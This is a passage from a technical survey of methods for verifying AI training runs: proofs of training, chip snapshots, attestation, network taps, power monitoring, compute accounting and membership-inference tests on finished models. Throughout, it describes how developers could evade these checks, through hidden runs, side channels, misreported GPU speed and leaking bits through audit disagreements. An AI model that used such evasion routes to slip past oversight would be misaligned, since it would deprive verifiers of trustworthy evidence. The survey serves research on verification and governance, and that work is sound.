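| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing the intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| About 10,600 proofs of various sizes | 0.33% | Calculation |
| Total | about 2–10% | |

For the example run, 2–10% is 1,300 to 6,700 GPU-hours, or $2,700 to $13,000. Even if this estimate is several times too low, the total is still far less than a full proof would cost.

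The saving comes from sampling, so the method has the same weakness as replay. Only 10 of those 10,600 proofs cover a complete step, out of 100,000 steps in the run. If 1% of the steps were false, there would be about a 90% chance that none of those ten proofs covered a false one, and the auditor would have to rely on the smaller proofs. Undeclared data is easier to look for, because the auditor can pick random positions in the batches and have the developer prove that the text there comes from the committed dataset. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 7 such checks would have a 99% chance of exposing a developer that doubled its data, and 49 would have the same chance of exposing one that added 10%. By the same formula, detecting the 1% of pirated books from the earlier example would take about 460 checks, and detecting the 250 poisoned documents would take about 22 million.

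The proofs are more confidential than replay because the auditor never sees the data, the weights or even the specification. They can also enforce a limit on total computation. The developer commits to the limit before training, and each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. This would suit treaty partners, who care more about the size of a run than about a few documents. However, somebody both sides trust would still have to read the specification.

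#### What nobody has built yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward half of a training step, which computes the gradient. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their target is a proof for a model with one million weights, 8,000 times smaller than the example model. They say a fundamental obstacle to this proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

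Repeating a training run exactly is also harder on large clusters than in the test. When several GPUs in one machine share each matrix, making the standard software combine their results in a fixed order cuts communication speed by 64–89%. The proposed solution is to write a special program for this step. Faulty hardware would also be a problem, because a run of that size might contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors that look just like small manipulations.

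The design covers only pretraining of dense models, in which every weight processes every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. For these models, the developer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove them. Reinforcement learning requires proof that the model itself generated the answers it was trained on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a program can grade, since these don't need a separately trained reward model.

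### Proofs that tolerate rounding

The sampling is necessary because the algebraic shortcuts for checking a matrix product assume exact arithmetic. They add the numbers in a different order from the chip, which changes the rounding in floating point, so they would reject even correct results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a shortcut that works for floating point would reduce the computation their proofs need by a factor of 10 to 100.

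*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, was a step towards one. It adapted sum-check to sums that are only approximately right. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, by Das, Gupta and colleagues (November 2026), extended this to whole calculations made of additions and multiplications. Both the developer and the verifier may round. The verifier always accepts a result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer and, with high probability, rejects one further away than a larger distance Δ.

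In the example with the four numbers, a false line gives the right value at only one point, but it gives almost the right value near that point. A cheater could therefore shrink the error slightly in each round until it fits within the tolerance. Das and colleagues prevent this by drawing all random choices from points on a circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how much an error shrinks. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check, so that a large initial error almost certainly exceeds the tolerance in every round.

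The result removes a theoretical reason for converting training to fixed-point arithmetic, and it includes a zero-knowledge version. But the work is theoretical and doesn't yet make a proof of training practical. In its analysis, the number of extra digits an honest prover needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive operations. A training run has millions of these, while the chips work with 16-bit numbers or smaller. Someone might find a tighter analysis, but for now the method looks more promising for single matrix products than for whole runs. Allowing a tolerance also leaves some room to cheat, as it does in replay.

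### Proving a score instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) has the developer prove only the finished model's loss on texts chosen by an auditor. This avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test.

A proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements for each kind of operation, many of them on made-up numbers. The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. It needs no gradients, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model.

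The method does not prove which data or algorithm produced the model, although its name stands for a proof of training. A model trained on pirated books would pass if it had the right loss, and so would a copy of another company's model. The proof could confirm that a secret model is as good as its developer claims, which is useful to customers and in the comparisons with reference algorithms described earlier.

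It could also help with the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues, which need only the loss on certain passages at successive checkpoints. Suppose a verifier of the example run tested 1,000 declared passages and 1,000 others for comparison, each at two checkpoints. At two minutes per proof, the 4,000 proofs would take about 133 GPU-hours. Committing to all 500 checkpoints in the required form would take about 150 more. The verifier would see the sampled passages but none of the weights. A developer unwilling to share its checkpoints could therefore still let an outsider check whether it used the data it declared.

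## Evidence from chips, networks and data centres

A proof or a successful replay can show that the declared run produced the declared weights, but not what else the developer did with its machines. The developer could copy the finished weights to another cluster, train them further on pirated books and sell the result. It could also train a second model in secret. In both cases, the record of the declared run would still be accurate.

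A developer with 1,000 GPUs has about 720,000 GPU-hours in a month. The example run uses 67,000 of them, so the developer could declare one such run and have time for nine more. A verifier needs evidence from the chips, the network cables or the power supply to find out what the machines did for the rest of the month.

### Chips that log fingerprints of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which every large training run leaves traces on the chips that did the work. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It works as follows:

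1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It keeps a hash of this snapshot on the chip or sends a signed hash to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a training record for every run, including small ones, and gives the verifier hashes of these records.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from an international directory of chip owners. Inspectors check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes.
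4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them.
5. The two sides replay samples of that record on a cluster they both trust, and check whether the run followed the rules.

If the developer hides a training run, it will have no record to explain the snapshots of the chips' weights from that run. The snapshots must happen at random moments, or the developer could load harmless weights just before each one. Inspectors are necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but most such attacks leave damage that an inspector can see.

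A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only some of its weights. Shavit argues that it would still be very hard to invent a second plausible training run that matches these partial snapshots. But nobody has proved this, and a state might use more computing power on the forgery than it used on the real run. The verifier can make forgery riskier by keeping some of its tests secret, much as nuclear inspectors do.

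The firmware has no simple way to recognise other work the chips do, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme would show only that no forbidden training took place on the others.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the verifier wants to catch runs of more than H operations. The developer owns C chips, each of which can do a operations a day, and the inspectors come once every T days. A run that fits between two inspections needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a fraction H/(aTC) of the total. If a chip saves f snapshots a day on average, it will have saved at least one during those T days with probability 1 − e⁻ᶠᵀ. The chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is therefore

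q = H/(aTC) · (1 − e⁻ᶠᵀ).

Inspecting s chips misses the run with probability (1 − q)ˢ. To catch it with probability p, the verifier has to inspect

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips in each period. Shavit also covers runs that last longer than one period and finds that spreading the work over more time hardly helps the cheat, because inspectors get more chances to pick each chip.

The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching the run. The figures are for a snapshot every ten days on average, inspections every 30 days, and chips that do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The first row applies the formula to the example run, and the other rows are Shavit's figures.

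| Size of the run (operations) | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 × 10²² (the example run) | 80,000 | 8 million |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Doubling the size of the run roughly halves the number of inspections. The scheme is therefore practical for runs near the 10²⁶ threshold but not for runs like the example, where inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of four fifths of the owner's chips every year.

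For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as these, and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. This would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors could do the work, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit. Snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set H to half the legal limit, but this requires about twice as many inspections.

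The scheme is weak at detecting brief additional training of a finished model. If a developer fine-tuned its model on eight chips for one day, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of the chips saved a snapshot. The inspectors would also have to pick a chip that had saved one.

### Attestation

A verifier would need fewer inspections if it could trust reports sent by the machines. Attestation is a way to produce such reports, and it has three parts.

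- **Measurement.** When the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. A security chip stores the result in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend it, which replaces the old value v with H(v ∘ h), where h is the new hash. The final value therefore depends on every program and on their order.
- **Signature.** The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The security chip signs this number and the register's value with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the key.
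- **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved software should give.

Most servers already have a suitable security chip, called a trusted platform module (TPM). It records which software started but doesn't protect that software from the machine's owner afterwards. In a trusted execution environment, the processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the owner can't read or change it. Manufacturers sell this as confidential computing, and NVIDIA's recent AI chips offer it.

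*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a startup. Their system, AICert, uses TPMs to certify fine-tuning. The TPM first measures the machine's firmware and system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and produces a signed certificate that ties them together. A verifier with a copy of the data can hash it and check whether the result matches the hash in the certificate. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training, so rounding differences don't matter.

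AICert was a proof of concept that worked only for fine-tuning with publicly available data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outsider had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could use such a certificate to confirm that the developer introduced no backdoors, but they also say that AICert doesn't detect poisoned data. The certificate identifies the dataset, but someone still has to check whether the data is harmless. It also covers only a single run, so a developer could rent another machine and train the model further there. To rule that out, every machine the developer uses would have to report its runs in this way.

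The verifier has to trust the manufacturer that certifies the keys, the people who reviewed the approved software, and the physical protection of the keys. Security researchers with physical access to a machine keep finding ways to break such protections, so attestation alone is weak evidence when a capable developer owns the hardware. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a great power.

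### Network taps

A verifier can also leave the chips alone and record what enters and leaves them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how two hostile states could do this:

1. A glass splitter on a fibre-optic cable sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a simple device without software. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends only the hashes out of the building.
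2. The developer receives a copy of everything the tap sends. It recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The developer stores the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer takes the matching traffic to an isolated audit room in its own building, where computers repeat the work and compare the results.

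If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check immediately. If the repeated work gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya considers this a serious difficulty. A developer that cheats can blame a bug, but a verifier that treats every bug as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. The two sides therefore need to find out how often systems fail the check when nobody has cheated, and agree in advance on how to investigate.

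Taps are easier to use on machines that serve customers than on machines that train. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' questions on its own, and the important traffic across its boundary is text. Training chips constantly exchange gradients. For the example model, one set of gradients at 2 bytes each is 16 GB, as much data as 4 billion tokens of text. A verifier could put the taps around the entire training cluster. If the developer's storage is outside that boundary, the taps would record the data going in and the checkpoints coming out, which the verifier could compare with the training record. Otherwise, the verifier would have to tap much faster links, probably by recording random samples of the light.

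A developer might send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes filters and jamming to keep these channels below about a kilobit a second, since blocking them completely would be much harder. At one kilobit a second, moving the 16 GB working copy of the example model would take four years, but sending out a handful of answers would take almost no time.

The verifier can also check for a hidden model in memory by filling the memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces under a strict deadline. If the developer had kept something else there, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine. Reading from local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while reading from another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can reliably measure this difference between servers. Filling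 the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours.

### Power measurement

Training and answering questions draw power in different patterns, which a sensor can record from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether these patterns can expose secret training. He used a coil outside the cable to record 23.4 hours of current while a GPU idled, trained and answered questions. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and answering questions, and treated anything that looked different as suspicious, so the model needed no examples of cheating.

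The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In another test, he hid training by alternating it with permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate may be too high for a large site. If each of 1,000 GPUs had its own monitor and the rate held, the monitors would raise about 114 false alarms an hour. A verifier could require several alarms in a row before acting, but brief training would then be easier to hide. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

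The recording of permitted work is another weak point. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the GPU idled, so the mistake was obvious. But if the developer secretly trained during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and later raise no alarm. The verifier should therefore control what runs during the recording. A state would also look for a sixth way to disguise training. Still, the result is encouraging for checking that machines declared as idle or serving customers aren't training, though the monitor can't show which data a declared training run used.

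### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting combines these kinds of evidence. The developer lists what all its chips did, and the verifier checks samples of the list. The two sides then work out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden run. The table shows an invented example for 1,000 GPUs over 30 days.

| Use | GPU-hours | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The declared training run | 67,000 | Sampled replay |
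| Serving customers | 480,000 | Network taps and repetition of random answers |
| Small experiments | 90,000 | Training records and a few replays |
| Repairs and idle time | 50,000 | Power measurement |
| Unexplained | 33,000 | – |
| Total | 720,000 | |

The unexplained time is half of what a second example run would need, so the verifier could rule out such a run if it trusted the other figures. But if the developer had invented only 7% of the time it reported spending on customers, it would have enough time for the whole run. Fine-tuning would fit into the unexplained time without any false entries.

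A developer can also hide GPU time by claiming that a real job ran more slowly than it did. If the developer of the example run claimed that each GPU did 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 4 × 10¹⁴, it could declare 89,000 GPU-hours and use the extra 22,000 for something else. A replay of the weights wouldn't reveal this, because the arithmetic is the same. To detect it, the verifier has to estimate how fast the job could have run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open problem.

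*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests making some chips physically unsuitable for large training runs, so that less chip time has to be accounted for. One example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection can carry text but not the gradients that many groups would have to exchange to train one model together.

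This helps more with larger runs. A single group of 128 chips could finish the example run in 22 days without an outside connection, but would need about 62 years for a run at the 10²⁶ threshold. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken the limit.

### A cluster that both sides trust

Replaying a rival developer's training requires machines that won't leak its data to the verifier or report false results to either side. Shavit proposes a cluster that both parties trust, with no outside connection. As in the public-data test, the developer brings its files there and only the result leaves.

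*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, develops this into a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. It can also protect the verifier's secrets, because neither side would see what the other had brought. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the test could train the model to pass it.

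Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya therefore tries to avoid needing chips that both sides trust. The audit room would have at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same input, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs matched. Both sides would have to approve only simple parts, such as the glass splitters and devices that let light through in one direction.

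Each side could still use commercial AI chips for the heavy computation. A small, carefully checked computer would send such a chip the inputs but not the result the developer claims, then compare the chip's output with that result. This would prevent a compromised chip from just copying the claimed result.

As with sampled replay, if 1% of the jobs are falsely declared, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however large the data centre is. But 0.1% of the jobs at a large site may be enough to fine-tune a model, and the same chance of catching that takes about 3,000 checks.

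### How ready the methods are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and two reports from July 2025 assess these methods for agreements between states. One of the reports, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, covers sites that use thousands of AI chips for months. In the other, Harack and colleagues also consider smaller sites and assume that algorithms may improve quickly.

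| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features in AI chips | Need better protection against tampering | Most detailed evidence, but severe security problems | Several years before enough chips have them |
| Devices added outside the chips | One version could be ready for existing chips in under two years | Can fit existing chips, but need more research and testing | Perhaps only several months of focused work |
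| Inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews | Inspections could start immediately | Closest to ready, with uncertain effectiveness | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to carry an agreement alone |
| Overall | Most methods need years of research, though more access can often substitute | States could probably get around the technical methods for now | Rules for data centres can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort |

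The reports agree that the technical methods were not ready. They differ most on the trusted data centre. Both systems that Harack and colleagues propose need one, so their optimism depends on states being able to build it together. Scher and Thiergart place more hope in on-site inspection. An agreement needs less new technology if inspectors can enter a building, count the chips and install cameras, but the monitored country has to let them in.

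Costs are more uncertain than timing. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about the cost of installing network devices on a large scale. Baker and colleagues say that relying on features inside the chips could require replacing insecure chips. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but this is a target, not an estimate.

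### What exists in late 2026

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo Design. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical test for finished models mentioned earlier, on one rack of NVIDIA chips. It is also working on power analysis and memory wiping.

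The pilot repeats parts of a job to check that the machines are running an approved model. This would help with the customer line in the accounting example, but it doesn't verify a training run. Amodo has described the pilot but has not given any results.

The startup Lucid Computing uses attestation. Its software runs inside a trusted execution environment and gives a yes or no answer on whether a chip is running a certain model or training one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*. Lucid also operates a test site with NVIDIA H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its evidence should be more reliable than a company's own tests. Amodo's account of the site reports no findings yet.

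MIRI's low-trust system is still a design. Some of its parts exist, such as software that reproduces a GPU's rounding for a 4-billion-parameter model and a network switch that removes hidden signals from traffic. But that switch is programmable, and nobody has made the fixed-circuit device that the design requires.

The field is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, repeated computation, sensors and proofs. But David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. The technical tools would then be a way to let the data centres restart.

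### Hidden sites, foreign chips and secrets

Taps and sensors can't detect training at sites that don't have them. Scher and Thiergart say a verifier should track chips instead of searching for buildings, because few factories can make advanced chips. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make the kind used for efficient training. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its owner. Harack and colleagues say intelligence agencies can also look for undeclared sites, for example by watching investments in power supplies.

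This works better for future chips than for the hundreds of thousands sold before any such system existed. Governments may never locate some of those earlier chips. A thousand hidden GPUs would be enough for the example run but far too few for a run at the 10²⁶ threshold. Hidden sites are therefore a greater problem for rules about particular data than for limits on the largest runs.

States may also refuse to trust foreign chips. Free Times reports that China rebuked NVIDIA in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Inspecting the chips can't easily dispel this suspicion, because researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip without altering its visible layout. Cankaya proposes letting each side build its own monitoring computers and accepting only results on which they agree. A dishonest party then couldn't forge a result alone, but it could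 block every result that went against it, so the states' agreement would have to limit how often results may be blocked.

Developers fear that verification will expose their data and weights. Keeping the plaintext in the building and releasing only hashes and short verdicts reduces this risk considerably. A compromised computer in the audit room could still leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a disagreement. Stealing the 16 GB working copy of the example model this way would take 128 billion disagreements, so a strict limit on disagreements protects the weights well. It protects short secrets less well, because a single disagreement could reveal, for example, whether a developer used a rival's model outputs.

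## Testing a finished model without the developer's help

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel usually has no access to the training records, checkpoints or data centre. She can send the model questions and, if the company has released the weights, compute the probability the model assigns to any text. Publishers and rival laboratories are often in the same position.

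### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the basic problem of querying a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and they call a text from the training data a member.

The simplest statistic is the model's loss on the text. As in the memorisation tests on checkpoints, a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. An outsider has no earlier checkpoint to compare with, but can use a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text d:

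S(d) = reference model's loss on d − suspect model's loss on d.

If the reference model has a loss of 2.45 on an article and the suspect model has a loss of 2.40, S is 0.05. The verifier flags every text whose S is above a threshold. If it flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, the true positive rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 1%.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. A test with an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

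### What the strongest tests achieve

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to find out whether earlier tests had failed for lack of reference models (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Each attack used 128 reference models, trained on different random halves of the same collection of texts. For models trained with one pass through a suitable amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest, with about 1 billion parameters, it was 0.553. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were not in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

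In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a model against a nearly ideal reference model. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their order. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training but replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs of similar documents, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair was included. The reference was the institute's original run, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data.

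The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once. The inserted document had the higher score in 85% of the pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. The table shows what these rates mean for someone screening 10,000 documents.

| Share of the documents that the model trained on | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
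|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 1 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 50% | 190 | 50 | 79% |

Without a reference model, the best statistic had an AUC of only 0.566.

With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but 5.5% of scientific papers. The detection rate for papers rose from 6% for those included once in the training data to 14% for those included twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight, although the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each. A novel with many copies on the web is therefore a better candidate for the test than an obscure one. The later training that turns a model into an assistant removed little of the evidence, leaving 89% of the average effect.

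### Why a high score doesn't prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a membership inference score can't convince a judge, however good the statistic becomes. The accuser has to show that a model trained without the text in question would be very unlikely to produce that score. To measure this probability, called the false positive rate, the accuser would have to train models on the developer's other data, which the accuser doesn't have.

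Even with the data, showing directly that the rate is below 1% would take at least a hundred comparison runs, which would cost about $13 million for the example run.

Accusers therefore estimate the rate from other texts that the model can't have seen, and Zhang and colleagues object to each way of choosing them:

- **Texts published after the model's training.** These differ from older texts in topic and style. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, demonstrated the problem by giving a well-known test older Wikipedia articles that the model had not trained on and recent ones that it had not trained on either. The test still separated them with an AUC of 0.7.
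- **Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date.** These are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source long before the official cutoff, or added newer data later. The comparison also says nothing about older works.
- **Unpublished drafts.** A final version differs in quality from a draft, and publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random over Leo Osborne. A model that never saw her books would still find the published version more probable, because it would have read reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

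In the OLMo experiment, this last effect was larger than the effect of inserting the paper itself. Most of the inserted text consisted of scientific papers, and the model's loss on papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out also fell, by 0.042 on average. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only another 0.023. An accuser who ignored this would mostly be measuring whether the model had been trained on similar papers.

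The argument applies to texts that already exist in one version, but not to texts to which the owner added some randomness before publication, because the owner then knows exactly how a model that never saw the text should behave.

### Planting a random marker

Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, it measures the suspect model's loss on the real number and on 9,999 other numbers drawn the same way. If the model didn't train on the article, the real number is equally likely to have any rank among the 10,000 losses, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the lowest. In general, if N candidates were equally likely and the real one has one of the k lowest losses, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The newspaper doesn't need a comparison model or any knowledge of the training data. Zhang and colleagues add the condition that nobody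 should read or reuse the number, so that it doesn't influence other pages.

The difficulty with planting text in training data to test for its use is getting the model to memorise it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, put the same random string into many documents by one owner. In their small models, marking more than about 200 documents did little to improve detection. They tested a large model, BLOOM-176B, using random-looking codes that already occurred in its training data, and could reliably detect those that had occurred at least 90 times. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put invented sentences into books. These sentences also had to be long and repeated many times before they could be detected in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.75.

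Repeated markers may be deleted before training, because developers routinely remove duplicate passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the wording of each copy to avoid this, but says a developer who knows about the markers could probably still remove them.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a method that avoids repetition by marking the whole text. The text's owner has a language model rephrase each document several times, each time with a different hidden pattern in its choice of words. The owner publishes one version of each document at random, keeps the others private, and later checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones.

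The test used four sets of exam questions. Each set appeared once in 6.7 billion tokens of further training for a 1-billion-parameter model and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The probability of getting such a strong result by chance was between 7 in a million and 7 in 10,000. The example run has 300 times as much data, so the evidence there could be weaker. The method suits exam questions and perhaps news summaries, but few novelists would publish a machine's rephrasing of their book. No kind of marker helps with works already in circulation.

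### Getting the model to recite the text

A long verbatim quotation is much stronger evidence than a score. If a model that never saw a passage gave each correct next token a probability of one quarter, its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Zhang and colleagues accept a verbatim quotation as proof that the model was trained on the passage if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt doesn't already contain it.

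However, most training texts can't be extracted. Among the training texts that Hayes and colleagues' test identified most confidently, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A failed attempt is therefore no evidence that the developer didn't use a text. Even a successful attempt doesn't show where the developer got the text, since the passage may have been quoted on another website.

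### Testing many documents together

An author usually wants to know about a whole body of work, and weak evidence adds up over many documents. Maini and colleagues call their method for this dataset inference:

1. The author supplies texts that the developer may have used, and a private set of comparable texts that it can't have seen.
2. A neutral party computes 52 membership scores for each text and uses half of the texts to learn which scores best separate the two sets.
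3. It combines the scores accordingly for the other half and tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar on average.

On Pythia models, about 1,000 texts were enough to recognise the training data from each of 20 sources, with no false alarms. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate. Reaching the same detection rate took 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published checkpoint of the model, which is a more realistic option.

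These results depend on the private texts being comparable. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly reported training on the papers more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more documents doesn't help, because the difference between the two kinds of text remains. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports false accusations even when both sets came from similar blogs, and warns that a dishonest author could deliberately choose unsuitable private texts.

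The alternatives to a private set are not yet reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two methods that need no private texts, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Under good conditions, with unseen texts from the same source, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. An author who wants to use it should probably set aside a random part of her work before publishing the rest.

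### Recognising the order of a known training run

A laboratory may suspect that a rival took its open model, trained it a little further and presented it as new. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues test for this using the stronger traces that recent training data leaves in a model, as described earlier. If the rival's model descends from the laboratory's, it should assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in the laboratory's training run than to those from early on.

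The laboratory takes a random sample of its training texts, where text xᵢ came at position tᵢ, and computes

ρ = rank correlation between log p(xᵢ) − log p₀(xᵢ) and tᵢ.

Here p is the probability that the rival's model gives to the text, and p₀ is the probability from an independent reference model. A rank correlation compares the order of two lists and is zero on average if they are unrelated. Because the laboratory shuffled its data at random, an independently trained model can favour the later texts only by chance, and the false positive rate is known exactly. The shuffle therefore serves the same purpose as a planted marker, without the laboratory having to add anything to the data.

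The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the laboratory can test very many texts. With n texts, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore unremarkable with 10,000 texts, but with a million it is ten times the level expected from chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that others had derived from the open Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. Three of the models that were hardest to detect had also become much worse at predicting text.

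The test also exposed a false description of training data. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. But its scores matched the order of the version with duplicates, a match that would occur by chance with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. The false description was presumably a mistake, but the same test would also detect a deliberate one.

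If the laboratory has only text that someone may have generated with its model, the test is harder. One version searches the text for phrases from successive training batches and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order and checks which of the resulting models assigns the text the highest probability. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but in small experiments it failed after further training on 1% as many documents as the original run used.

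The laboratory needs the order of its own training data for all of this, and an outsider can confirm the result only if the laboratory shares some of that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only an uncontroversial part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

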